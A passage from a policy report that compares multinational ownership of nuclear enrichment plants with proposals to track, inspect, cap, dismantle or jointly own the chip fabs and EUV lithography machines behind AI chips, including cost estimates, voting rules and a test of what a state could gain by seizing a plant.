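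| States turn a national plant into a joint one | The partners | Needs no new plant | Hard to manage, and existing owners have property rights |
| States build a new joint plant | The partners | Many eyes on the operation | May spread know-how and lose money |

The group recommended introducing such measures gradually. It listed long-term contracts and supply guarantees first, then voluntary joint ownership, and finally stronger regional arrangements if nuclear power expanded.

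The IAEA group kept its proposals voluntary because of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which all but five members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear technology. As long as a member keeps its promise, the treaty doesn't stop it from building an enrichment plant. The group concluded that a rule allowing only multinational plants would change this bargain. States without nuclear weapons would probably agree only if the five nuclear powers also followed the rule and took further steps towards disarmament. Many of these states already complained that the nuclear powers had restricted trade in the technology and done too little to disarm.

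Earlier efforts had faced similar problems. Between 1975 and 1987, four international studies and committees, and a UN conference, considered joint plants, shared plutonium stores or guaranteed supply. They generally found the ideas technically feasible, but governments couldn't agree on what a state should have to promise in order to take part. Interest faded as the growth of nuclear power slowed.

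States also had little to gain from joining a multinational arrangement. In 2004 the world's enrichment plants could supply about 50 million separative work units a year, but demand was only 38 million. The IAEA group described a Finnish reactor whose owner, within two years, had bought uranium from mines in seven countries and enrichment from three companies. A state in good standing could easily buy fuel without joining. A state that feared sanctions had more use for guaranteed supply, but other states also had more reason to cut it off.

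The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment in a 2009 agreement with the United States. In exchange it got American nuclear cooperation, but no share in an enrichment plant.

### A consortium with Iran

Negotiators have considered joint ownership several times in the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme, and each time they have disagreed about where to put the plant. Russia's 2005 offer would have put it in Russia. In October 2006 an Iranian official suggested that France organise enrichment inside Iran instead. The proposal surprised the French government, which denied that any such talks were taking place (Bellona (2006)). The location matters because the host can learn from the plant and seize it, while the other partners depend on the host for their fuel.

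Iran and the United States discussed a regional consortium in the spring of 2025, in talks mediated by Oman. It would have supplied Iran and some of its Arab neighbours, with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates the most often mentioned partners. Iran was willing to admit partners to a plant on its own soil but wouldn't accept a plant abroad instead. The United States wanted enrichment in Iran to end. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, two days before the next round of talks, and American aircraft bombed the enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow on 22 June. A longer American and Israeli war against Iran began in February 2026.

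By June 2026, Iran had let IAEA inspectors visit only the Bushehr power station. *Gulf and European states raise concern over Iran's nuclear programme* (Massoud, 2026) reported that other governments saw no civilian justification for Iran's enrichment of 440 kilograms of uranium to 60 percent. That uranium contains about 264 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for one bomb, so Iran's material could supply about ten if enriched further.

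Later diplomacy has concentrated on this stockpile. In September 2026 Iran offered to dilute it and transfer it to a third party, according to *Iran offers uranium compromise as part of plan to break US deadlock* (Harisi, 2026). A draft agreement reported at the end of October also mentioned a transfer abroad, with China and Russia as guarantors (*Draft US-Iran framework outlines possible transfer of enriched uranium to 3rd country*, i24NEWS, 2026). In November, however, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council insisted that the uranium would stay in the country (*Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*, RFE/RL). Iran also sent a new nuclear proposal through Qatar that month, but said it would discuss the proposal only after the United States met seven demands, according to *Iran reviews mediators' proposals on nuclear program's future* (The Jerusalem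 Post).

The proposed consortium no longer seems to be part of the negotiations. The idea might return if the fighting ends for good, but Iran's experience since 2025 has probably made it even less willing to rely on a plant in another country.

### What joint ownership prevented

Nobody is known to have diverted uranium from a jointly owned plant to make a bomb. It is hard to give joint ownership much of the credit, though, because Urenco's plants were also under international inspection, and Japan has run a national enrichment plant under inspection with no known diversion either.

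Black-box arrangements, in which partners use equipment without learning how it works, protected technology better than Urenco did. The IAEA group concluded that Urenco's model suits partners that already know how to enrich uranium, while Eurodif's is safer when most partners don't. Owners of a jointly run fab would have to choose between the same two models.

Joint ownership may also have discouraged some new national plants. Belgium, Italy, Spain, Armenia, Kazakhstan and Ukraine never built one. But these countries could buy fuel on the open market and had no strong reason to want a plant. Iran did want one, and its 10 percent stake in Eurodif did not dissuade it. Pakistan, which had no stake in Urenco, built its own plant with knowledge taken from there.

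No host has tried to seize a joint plant from its partners. France, Britain and Russia already had nuclear weapons and would have gained little by doing so. The other hosts, Germany and the Netherlands, had no nuclear weapons but had American protection. These cases therefore offer almost no evidence on whether foreign partners could stop a host that badly wanted what its plant could make.

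## Proposals to inspect, cap or close chip fabs without owning them

No one appears to have proposed a detailed equivalent of Urenco for chip fabs. Existing proposals would leave TSMC and its competitors in charge of their plants but let someone else track the chips, inspect the plants, limit what they make or close them. Koopmanschap and Barten's 2026 review of eight plans for controlling AI hardware lists no ownership option in its tables.

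The idea of slowing AI by regulating chip fabs predates the current boom. In *Slowing Moore's Law*, written in the early 2010s, Gwern argued that governments could delay software copies of human brains this way, because such copies would need enormous computing power. Fewer than 14 companies then did most of the world's chip manufacturing. Twenty could make chips at 130 nanometres, but only five at 22. To the objection that regulation would push chipmakers into many small fabs, Gwern replied that small fabs would make chips more expensive and slow progress, which was the aim. The essay considered regulation, withdrawing subsidies, and penalties up to military force, but did not try to show that slowing down would be a good idea. The journalist Matthew Yglesias later made a similar argument about ASML.

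### Tracking chips from the fab

The least demanding requirement would be to keep an honest record of every chip. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, companies that wanted to track chips used to send employees to watch a production run and follow the chips to their destination.

A fab can now do part of this electronically, by blowing tiny fuses to write a number into each die while it is still on the wafer. The number usually gives the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on it. An inspector can read it through test pins on the circuit board without opening the chip. Nobody can restore a blown fuse, so a smuggler could spoil a number but would find it very hard to change it to a chosen one.

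Cankaya, in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, infers that TSMC keeps a list of these numbers and urges it to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the list. This is a short code, calculated from the whole list, that changes if anyone alters an entry. TSMC could publish it without revealing the numbers, and inspectors could later use it to confirm that nobody had changed the list. TSMC does face a risk from insiders. In August 2025 Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, over the alleged theft of secrets about its 2-nanometre process.

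A fingerprint can't show that the original list was complete. Cankaya considers a false original list far-fetched, since someone would have had to make secret chips before governments had much reason to want them. That argument is fair for chips already made, but less convincing for chips made after a treaty, when a government would have a motive to keep some off the list.

The list also doesn't show where a chip went. Belfield would add a registry of transfers, which could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If a chip went missing, the last recorded holder would be responsible. Auditors would visit sites at random along the supply chain, from fabs to data centres. They wouldn't need to check every chip, because a frontier training run uses so many that random checks would probably catch a large diversion.

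Most known smuggling happens after chips leave the fab. Epoch AI reports that US prosecutors have accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips to China through another company. Perfect production records at TSMC would have proved that those chips were made, but someone would still have had to notice that they were missing.

### Inspecting the fab

Inspectors at a fab could also check whether the chips match their approved designs. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) raise this idea in *Verification for International AI Governance* because a chip might contain hidden circuits that get around its own controls. They use the idea to show the size of the problem and do not recommend it as a policy.

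*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to detect tampering from chip design through manufacture and concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. It proposes combining several, applying the strictest checks to the most critical chips, and using neutral third parties as verifiers.

Inspectors might also learn secrets. Harack and colleagues think a person walking through a data centre would see little that was secret. A fab is probably more sensitive, because competitors would like to know which machines it uses and how they are set up.

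*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* grades how ready these measures are.

| Measure | Readiness | Meaning of the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Watching for the construction of new fabs | High | No technical obstacle |
| Confirming that a fab has shut down | High | No technical obstacle |
| Restricting equipment and materials | Medium | Needs significant work |
| Inspecting working fabs | Medium | Needs significant work |
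| Checking that new chips carry built-in controls | Low | No working prototype |

By these grades, checking that a fab has closed is easier than checking what a working fab makes. Satellites and electricity monitoring can show that a plant is idle, but they can't show whether a working plant is making phone processors or AI chips. For much the same reason, the 1946 consultants wanted to reserve whole plants for international control.

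The best-known plan that relies on inspection is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. It is a recommendation written as a story in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down and delay superintelligence until 2040. Its rules for fabs are light. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, factories that make AI chips, companies that buy them and data centres that house them would all register with the government and accept inspections.

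Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, compares these rules to American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax, whose makers also register and accept inspections. He guesses that the rules would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of regulatory burden to about the 95th, and raise prices by perhaps a few percent. He adds that American rules from January 2026 already require chipmakers selling certain chips to China to have an outside laboratory confirm the chips' performance.

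The comparison with Xanax works for cost but less well for trust. A drug inspector enforces the government's own law against a private company, whereas under Plan A the government itself might want to cheat. Registration in Washington would reassure Beijing only if Chinese officials could check the results, and American officials would need the same access to the results for Chinese fabs. Plan A's main protection comes later, from software on the chips in data centres that would eventually let either government stop the chips at any time.

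### Supplying only states that accept oversight

Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to states that met safety standards. A new International AI Agency would set the standards and help monitor compliance. A state that fell short would lose its supply until it complied again. The agreement is modelled on Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which members may export nuclear material and equipment only to states that accept IAEA safeguards.

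Under Belfield's proposed agreement, a fab would report transfers, accept audits and build security features into its chips. The agreement would need active support from only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield expects the agency to begin with American allies and without China. Belfield accepts that the agreement would encourage smuggling and home-grown supply chains, and that excluded states would resent it as many resent the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

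Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024), named after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, proposes a similar arrangement. Member states would regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits of safe systems (especially with states that would otherwise miss out), and use export controls to stop non-members from undercutting the first two commitments. Fabs matter to the plan mainly because the members control who can buy the chips.

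The threat to withhold chips is stronger when chips are scarce, and CNAS judges that the 2026 shortage has increased American leverage. But the threat has little effect on a state that makes its own chips. If the United States or Taiwan broke the rules, other members could refuse to sell it new chipmaking equipment, which Belfield's proposal would also control, but its existing fabs would keep running for some time. Both proposals therefore put much more pressure on buyers than on the states that host the fabs.

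### Capping and halting production

The most detailed rules for fabs are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. The United States and China would lead the agreement as the first two members of its Executive Council. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate monitoring.

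Under Article VI, this technical body would oversee monitoring of every plant that makes or might be making AI chips. Monitoring would cover both processors and high-bandwidth memory, from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly to installation in a declared data centre. If tracking at a plant was impossible or wasn't happening, AI chip production there would have to stop until the body was satisfied.

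This rule puts the burden of proof on the fab. A fab that inspectors could not observe would be in breach, even if they could not show that it had cheated. Of these proposals, this one is closest to the 1946 idea that a plant's existence is itself a breach, although here a plant can become lawful by letting inspectors in.

Treaty members could normally sell AI chips to one another, with tracking, but both Council members would have to agree to any transfer of AI chipmaking equipment. The Council could also limit world production of AI chips each year, while allowing enough to replace old chips and expand modestly. Article VIII would restrict research into better ways to make AI chips, which would slow the advances that make any fixed boundary go out of date.

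The draft cites a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as a precedent. The treaty allowed American and Soviet inspectors to watch the gates of certain former missile plants for 13 years, and to weigh and sometimes X-ray any vehicle big enough to carry a missile. A fab's gates would be harder to watch because a standard carrier, which holds 25 wafers, or 750 AI chips at 30 per wafer, would fit in a car.

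Under the MIRI draft treaty, states that broke the rules would face sanctions and visa bans, and other members could disrupt dangerous AI projects if necessary. Each Council member could veto the technical body's decisions, and the Council itself would act only by consensus. Baruch's plan had ruled out a veto on punishment, but the MIRI draft gives a veto to the two governments most able to break the rules, so enforcement against either would probably depend on the other acting alone.

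Taiwan is another difficulty, because it makes most AI chips and many governments do not recognise it as a state. The draft suggests copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangements. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States.

Plan A, by contrast, tries to slow the discovery of better algorithms and lets computing power keep growing. It would limit consumer chips only if their production seemed likely to reach about twice today's level. Governments could then cap production and let companies trade permits, or require consumer chips to be unable to train AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, linking 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers could be enough to train one frontier model, so a much larger stock would make a secret project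 more plausible. In the AI Futures Project's online discussion of the plan, one commenter preferred to restrict the supply of computing power heavily and let research on algorithms continue, and thought this might gain 15 to 30 years.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* includes a measure stricter than a cap, a "Chip Production Moratorium" that would stop the manufacture of new AI chips worldwide. Rival states would need to confirm only that nobody was producing cutting-edge chips, which is easier than checking how data centres use them. As a last resort, one state might impose the halt alone. The moratorium was attractive partly because most of the chips had not yet been made. In July 2025 the paper cited forecasts that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. Each year of delay therefore adds to the stock of existing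 chips, which the moratorium would not cover.

The MIRI draft would let production of new AI chips continue, because they have many safe uses, with a ban as a fallback if monitoring proves impossible. A ban would also require some inspection, since fabs that stopped making AI chips could still make other chips.

### Dismantling the fabs

The most drastic proposal came from a reader of Plan A, who asked why two governments with enough political will for that plan wouldn't dismantle the supply chain instead. China and America's allies would destroy many of the existing AI chips, the fabs, the EUV machines and the equipment for building them. They would also disperse the teams that knew how to do the work. In the AI Futures Project's discussion, the reader estimated that if the agreement later collapsed, it would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train cutting-edge models again.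 By comparison, the consultants in 1946 had hoped for a year or more of warning if a state seized an atomic plant.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, replied that dismantling might be as good as Plan A or better, but that it made him worry more about secret projects. A government that had hidden 100,000 AI chips would gain little from them under Plan A, because everyone else would have far more, but in a world without new chips the same stock might be the largest anywhere. He imagined negotiations in 2040 that had dragged on for years while a secret project made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient and came close to automating AI research. Even with algorithms no better than GPT-4's, 100,000 A100 chips could repeat that model's training in about three weeks.

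The reader thought that governments frightened enough to blow up their own EUV machines wouldn't start a secret project. If one did, the reader thought spies had an over 70 percent chance of finding it, and expected other states to bomb it. The reader added that the hidden chips would wear out, perhaps within five years, with no replacements on sale. Another participant answered that fear isn't enough to prevent secret projects, since each government could still gain power by building a slightly stronger AI than the agreement allowed. Kokotajlo didn't think it was obvious which plan would do better against secret projects.

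Dismantling would force phones, laptops and servers back to older processes, so it is hard to accept the reader's further belief that it wouldn't have huge effects outside the AI industry. Governments would also have to dismantle or inspect many DUV fabs, which could still make A100-class chips, and this would raise the cost to ordinary industry further.

| Proposal | Duty on the fab | Who checks | What happens on breach |
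|---|---|---|---|
| Cankaya's chip record | Keep a list that nobody can secretly alter | Inspectors who compare chips with the list | No penalty, but the list provides evidence |
| Plan A | Register and accept inspections | Governments | No special penalty for fabs, though either government could eventually stop the chips in data centres |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Report transfers, accept audits, add security features | Auditors, with an international agency checking buyer states | The last holder answers for missing chips, and states that don't comply lose supply |
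| Chips for Peace | Follow the members' export rules | Member governments | Export controls on non-members |
| MIRI draft | Accept monitoring and any cap on output | Coalition Technical Body and member states | Production stops where monitoring fails, with sanctions or disruption for serious breaches |
| Chip Production Moratorium | Stop making AI chips | Rival states | Possible enforcement by one state alone |
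| Dismantling | Close permanently | Mainly intelligence agencies | Probably military attack |

### Why the authors stop short of ownership

These proposals barely discuss who should own fabs, so their reasons for not changing ownership have to be partly inferred. The MIRI draft comes closest, in a note that says data centres could stay in private hands if they accepted monitoring. The same reasoning would apply to fabs, since ownership may not matter if inspectors can see what a plant makes.

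One likely reason is that there are few plants to watch, fewer than 20 by an earlier estimate. The American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant, and at that rate 20 fabs would need 40 people. The 1946 consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single enrichment plant, which would mean 6,000 for 20 fabs. The real figure is probably in between, but even 6,000 people would cost far less than buying TSMC. The consultants objected to the number of inspectors needed, but they also expected inspectors to fall behind the technology, and Ilhan and colleagues' doubts about detecting tampering suggest that this could happen at fabs too.

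Chips are also easier to count than uranium because they are separate objects, and each can carry its own number. But many dies fail, so an operator could report a few good ones as faulty. Suppose a fab with ten EUV machines processes 15,000 wafers a month, with 60 AI dies on each, of which 30 work. If the operator declared only 29 working dies per wafer, it could hide 15,000 a month. In less than two months it would have as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4, though it would still need memory and packaging for them.

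Inspectors could close this gap by watching the tests and the destruction of failed dies. The MIRI draft already has a suitable rule for data centres, under which broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction. Applying that rule at the fab would make counting a fairly strong safeguard without changing who owns the fab.

The most important reason these proposals stop short of ownership is probably political. Governments have long inspected private factories, but international ownership would require Taiwan, South Korea and the United States to give up some of their most valuable companies. Belfield's plan also depends on the leverage America and its allies get from controlling the supply chain, and they would have to share that leverage with an international owner.

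Even so, inspection has always been politically difficult. Belfield notes that the IAEA's model agreement on inspections came only in the early 1970s, more than a decade after the agency's founding. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons because they feared for their trade secrets. Chipmakers would have similar fears.

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that Washington would not accept Plan A's concessions to China, and that Beijing would see a deal preserving a decisive American lead as containment. The Soviet Union made much the same complaint in 1946. Leaving fabs in private hands does not settle this dispute over which country ends up ahead.

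### Would inspectors come too late?

Even perfect inspection would not have answered the 1946 objection that a state can run a plant lawfully and later use it to make bombs. Inspectors at a chip fab could at least examine the chip designs, but they could only report on what the fab was doing at the time. If the host country expelled them, it would keep the building, the machines and the staff.

The MIRI draft aims to prevent a rapid breakout by capping how many AI chips a fab can make. But most of the world's advanced capacity makes other chips, which the cap would not limit. If AI took up 12 percent of a country's advanced wafers and the government switched all the rest to AI, it could produce about eight times as many AI processors. The first would be ready roughly half a year after the switch. Memory and packaging would limit the total unless the government had stockpiled memory or expanded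 its packaging lines beforehand.

A half-year warning is shorter than the consultants wanted and much shorter than the 10 to 20 years claimed for dismantling fabs. To lengthen the warning without closing fabs, a treaty would have to limit capacity as well as output, including the capacity for phone and laptop chips. The draft's control over equipment transfers would help limit new fabs but do little about those already running in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States.

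States would also keep competing under Plan A or the Secure Chips Agreement. A government could lawfully subsidise new fabs at home in case the agreement collapsed, and its rivals would have reason to do the same. The 1946 consultants feared this kind of rivalry most. International ownership would end the lawful race if it came with a ban on national fabs, but the host country could still seize the plant. Against that risk, ownership would improve on inspection only if the host couldn't run the fab properly without the owner's engineers, spare parts and suppliers.

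## What a multinational owner of fabs and EUV lithography would control

An international body could buy TSMC's leading fabs, buy ASML's EUV business, or build its own fab while states freeze their existing ones. No published plan works out any of these options, so the three designs below are this report's own, based on company figures and nuclear precedents, and the calculations are rough.

### Buying TSMC's leading fabs

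TSMC had a market value of $1.89 trillion on 17 November 2026, according to the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻's *台积电股价下跌2.2% 总市值跌破1.9万亿美元* (2026). That value changes a lot, and at the end of March it was $1.427 trillion, according to figures from the accounting firm PwC in Taipei Times' *TSMC doubles market cap, climbs to ninth in rankings* (2026). At November's price, a bare majority of the shares would cost nearly $1 trillion, before the premium buyers usually pay to take over a company.

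The body wouldn't need the older fabs. TSMC's 5-nanometre and newer processes brought in 69 percent of its wafer revenue in the third quarter (황, 2026, *TSMC, 10월 매출 5869억 대만달러 '역대 최대'⋯전년比 59.7% 급증*). If the fabs for those processes make up the same share of the company's value, they are worth about $1.3 trillion. But they share engineers, research and customers with the rest of TSMC, so separating them would be difficult.

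Buildings and machines account for only part of this price. Even twenty fabs at the cost of the proposed Texas plant would come to $452 billion. Investors are mostly paying for TSMC's engineers, manufacturing recipes and expected orders. The engineers could leave after a sale, so the body would probably have to keep TSMC's management as its operator.

The body could borrow much of the money. TSMC kept 51 percent of its third-quarter revenue as net profit, and at that margin its fourth-quarter forecast implies annual profit of more than $100 billion. Interest at 4 percent on $1.89 trillion would be about $76 billion a year. Profit at that level would cover the interest, although heavy spending on new fabs would leave little to spare. This assumes that the body sells as many chips as it can, and limiting AI chips would reduce the income it needs to pay its debts.

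Shares alone would not give the body much control. Foreign investors already own roughly 70 percent of TSMC, yet Taiwan's government still decides which processes the company may use abroad. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take 9.9 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants it had already promised, but it got no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also received an option to buy another 5 percent if Intel came to own less than 51 percent of its chipmaking business.

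The Intel deal shows that a government can become a large shareholder in a leading chipmaker quickly and without resistance. But Washington took the stake partly to keep the fabs American, and the option would make it costlier for Intel to sell a majority of them to anyone, including an international body. To control the fabs, the body would need powers that owning shares does not provide, such as the right to set output, approve customers and station its own staff there. Taiwan would have to grant these powers over its fabs by treaty.

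Buying TSMC would leave Samsung's and Intel's EUV fabs under national control. To control all advanced chip fabrication, the international body would have to buy those fabs too or persuade South Korea and the United States to close them.

### Buying ASML, or only its machines

ASML is worth only about a third as much as TSMC, and buying it would give the body some power over every company that uses EUV. *ASML-Aktie +3%* (2026), a German market report, put ASML's value at about €600 billion in mid-October. The shares were falling in early December on fears about exports (Schröder, *ASML-Aktie*, 2026).

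EUV machines bring in a little under half of ASML's revenue from new machines, but the EUV business would be hard to buy separately because its staff and suppliers also work on DUV machines. A buyer of the whole company would get both, along with the minority stake in the Zeiss subsidiary that makes the mirrors. The purchase would be hard to finance. ASML made a net profit of about €5 billion in the third quarter, according to figures in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026). Interest of 4 percent on €600 billion would be €24 billion a year, somewhat more than the €20 billion or so that ASML would earn in a year at that rate.

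A much cheaper version would leave ASML in private hands and make the body the only lawful buyer of its EUV machines. Evertiq's *ASML* puts the price at over €200 million each. At €200 million, the 65 or so machines ASML can make in 2026 would cost €13 billion, and the roughly 280 in use would cost €56 billion to buy new. The body could lease the machines to TSMC, Samsung, Intel and the memory companies, and recover most of the cost in fees.

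Leasing EUV machines would resemble the 1946 plan for atomic energy more closely than buying shares would. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed leasing nuclear fuel for the right of entry that came with the lease. ASML's engineers already work inside its customers' fabs, and under a lease, the people who repaired an EUV machine could also report how many wafers it had printed and whether anyone had moved it.

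New machines quickly become a large share of the total. If 280 machines were in use when a treaty began and ASML then delivered 85 in the first year and 110 in the second, as its expansion plans would allow, the new ones would make up 41 percent of all machines after two years. A body that allocated only new machines would have little power in its first year and a lot by its third. Controlling upgrades would give it some influence over the older machines. In October 2026 ASML's chief executive said that its business upgrading installed machines had been surprisingly strong, according to trend's *ASML erzielt Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal* (2026).

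Owning the EUV machines wouldn't give the multinational body control over chips that fabs make with DUV alone. The body would know which designs were on the wafers only if the lease gave its staff access to the photomasks.

### Building a joint fab and freezing the rest

In the third design, states would keep their existing fabs but promise not to add EUV machines or introduce newer processes. A joint company would build all new leading-edge capacity, and TSMC or another experienced firm might run it under contract.

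This would be the easiest option for existing owners, because they wouldn't have to sell anything. It would also take the longest to have much effect. A $23 billion fab like the one proposed for Texas would take at least four years to build and, with ten EUV machines, could process about 15,000 wafers a month. TSMC's 3- to 5-nanometre fabs already process about 250,000 a month, if Epoch AI's estimates of world output and TSMC's share are right. The joint company would therefore need more than a dozen such plants to match TSMC's capacity at the start of the freeze. Until then, the frozen fabs could make far more AI chips than the joint ones.

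In the early years, most of the body's control would come from the freeze. Satellites would reveal a new fab, but inspectors would have to enter existing fabs to check that they had not received new machines. If the body also controlled EUV sales, it could send all new EUV machines to the joint plants.

The closest published plan covers joint AI development but not joint fabs. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that mid-sized economies, which it calls "bridge powers", pool their chips, researchers and data to train frontier models. It cites the European physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. It projects that in 2028 a leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion and a leading training run $6.6 billion. A cluster would therefore cost about as much as a fab, though one fab supplies many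 clusters.

The Oxford-linked blueprint has two political advantages over the designs for fabs. It creates something new, so no company loses a plant, and it doesn't need the agreement of the United States or China. But Abecassis and colleagues advise against trying to remove every foreign dependency at once. The partnership they propose would still have to buy chips, so it would depend on whoever controlled the fabs.

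| Design | What the body would hold | Order of cost | States that must agree at the start | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's leading fabs | Plants, process knowledge and customer orders | $1.3 trillion or more | Taiwan, and the United States for plants there | Samsung and Intel |
| All of ASML | New machines, upgrades, servicing and designs | About €600 billion | The Netherlands, the United States, Germany | Chips made with DUV |
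| EUV machines only, leased to fabs | Title to the machines and a right of entry | €13 billion to €22 billion a year for new ones | The same, plus the states that host fabs | Chips made with DUV, and older machines until the body buys them |
| A new joint fab | One plant, then several | $23 billion each | Every state that has a leading fab | The frozen fabs' existing output |

### Votes and allocation

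Treaty negotiators would have to settle separately who collects the profits and who decides where the chips or machines go. If votes were proportional to investment, the largest investors could outvote the rest. Urenco's three governments avoided this by giving each government a veto, but they were allies and needed the veto mostly to block exports of technology. A veto over ordinary deliveries would let any member block supplies to all the others.

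The rule for deadlock may therefore matter more than the number of votes. To prevent any one member from halting the supply, deliveries could continue under an agreed formula unless a large majority voted to stop them. Only changes to the formula or transfers of technology would need unanimity. But a state preparing to break the treaty would keep receiving chips while the others gathered votes.

The allocation formula would be at least as hard to agree on. Abecassis and colleagues put the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the European Union's at 5 percent. China would reject allocation by current share, because it would preserve the American lead. Allocation by population would give the United States about 4 percent. A compromise might leave existing chips alone and divide only the new ones. Suppose the United States and China each received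 40 percent of new compute and everyone else 20 percent. By the time the world's stock had doubled, the American share would be 57.5 percent and China's 27.5 percent, so the American lead would have shrunk from five to one to about two to one.

Allocating EUV machines would be simpler than allocating chips. An owner of the fabs would have to decide on millions of chips for thousands of customers, including phone companies, while an owner of the EUV machines would make fewer than a hundred decisions a year at current output. Each decision would be large, because one machine printing only AI processors could support about 45,000 a month. ASML already has to ration its machines because it can't meet demand, and some customers reportedly want to place orders for 2029 and 2030.

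### Can anyone switch the machines off?

In 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML could remotely disable its EUV machines in Taiwan if China invaded. According to the South China Morning Post's summary of the story, *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*, American officials had raised the danger of an invasion with the Dutch and Taiwanese governments. ASML then reassured Dutch officials that it could shut the machines down. The Netherlands had also simulated an invasion to assess the risks.

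All of this comes from unnamed people, and ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready* and Evertiq carry the same Bloomberg story, so they don't confirm it independently. The claim is plausible because a manufacturer that diagnoses faults remotely has some access to the machine's software, but nobody has demonstrated the shutdown in public.

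The switch's value to an international owner would depend on how it works. If ASML has to send a command, soldiers could defeat the switch by cutting the fab's outside connections first. If the machine instead needs a fresh authorisation every few days, cutting those connections would stop it within days. The second type is safer against seizure, but in normal times a network failure or a hacker could halt much of the world's chipmaking. Bloomberg's account doesn't reveal which type ASML has.

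Withholding servicing would work more slowly, but the evidence for it is better. In 2022 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN that an invader would find the fabs inoperable, because they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers for materials, spare parts and software. Evertiq adds that EUV machines need many technicians, who would probably leave in an invasion. American legislators also see servicing as a means of control. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill, would bar ASML from servicing chip machines in China as well as from selling them there, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

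### The seizure test

The 1946 consultants hoped a government that seized a plant would need a year or more to gain an important military advantage. For a fab, the delay depends on how long the EUV machines would keep running and how many chips the host government could finish before the machines stopped.

Neither ASML nor TSMC has published a figure for how long an EUV machine runs without outside servicing. One part that wears out gives a sense of scale. The machine vaporises about 50,000 droplets of tin a second, and some of the tin ends up on the mirror that collects the light. If each billion droplets cost the mirror a fraction k of its reflectivity, then after n billion droplets the share that remains is

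share = e^(−k × n)

A machine that runs all day uses 4.32 billion droplets. If the mirror loses 0.1 percent of its remaining reflectivity per billion droplets, its reflectivity halves in about 160 days. At 0.05 percent, that takes about 320 days. Both rates are assumptions. Another part might fail sooner, but the host could also strip some machines to repair others. It seems possible that machines would keep running for anywhere from a few weeks to a year.

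Other supplies that fabs need, such as helium, might run out first. Qatar produced 34 percent of the world's helium until the war in Iran halted its production, as the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) points out.

A fab would still contain many unfinished chips if its EUV machines stopped on the first day. At 250,000 wafers a month and about four months per wafer, TSMC has around a million advanced wafers in progress. If 12 percent are for AI and each yields 30 working dies, that is 3.6 million AI processors. If half of those wafers had already had their last EUV exposure, the host could finish 1.8 million processors, 72 times the number of chips used to train GPT-4, provided it kept the rest of the fab running.

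If the machines ran at full speed for another three months, the host could put AI designs on all 750,000 new wafers. That is enough for about 22 million processors, nearly twice what the four largest AI chip designers used in 2025. The last wafers would leave the fab more than half a year after the seizure. The host would also need enough packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory. Most of that memory comes from South Korean companies, and other states could refuse to sell it to the host.

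A seized enrichment plant is more dangerous than a seized fab in almost every respect. Modern centrifuges run for years without maintenance, so the host could operate the plant alone. A plant with a capacity of a million separative work units a year, which is small by commercial standards, could in principle turn reactor fuel into enough weapons-grade uranium for two bombs a day if its operators rearranged the centrifuges. The host could use each bomb as a threat as soon as it was built. A fab's host would get a large one-time supply of chips as the plant declined, and would still have to train and use a model before it could threaten anyone.

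Fabs do worse on the consultants' other requirement, that a seizure should leave the remaining states about as well off as the host. If a government seized TSMC's plants in Taiwan, everyone else would immediately lose most of their supply of advanced processors. The seizing government could offer to keep exporting in return for concessions. If the international body switched off the machines, it would cut off its own members, so they might hesitate to do it. The 1946 proposal was to spread the plants among countries, and fabs would have to be spread out too.

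Production of EUV machines is already spread across three countries. ASML assembles the machines in the Netherlands, but makes key parts of the light source in San Diego and buys its mirrors and lasers from Germany. The Dutch government couldn't finish many machines without American and German parts, even if it seized ASML's headquarters. But any of the three countries could stop production on its own.

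### What Taiwan would be giving up

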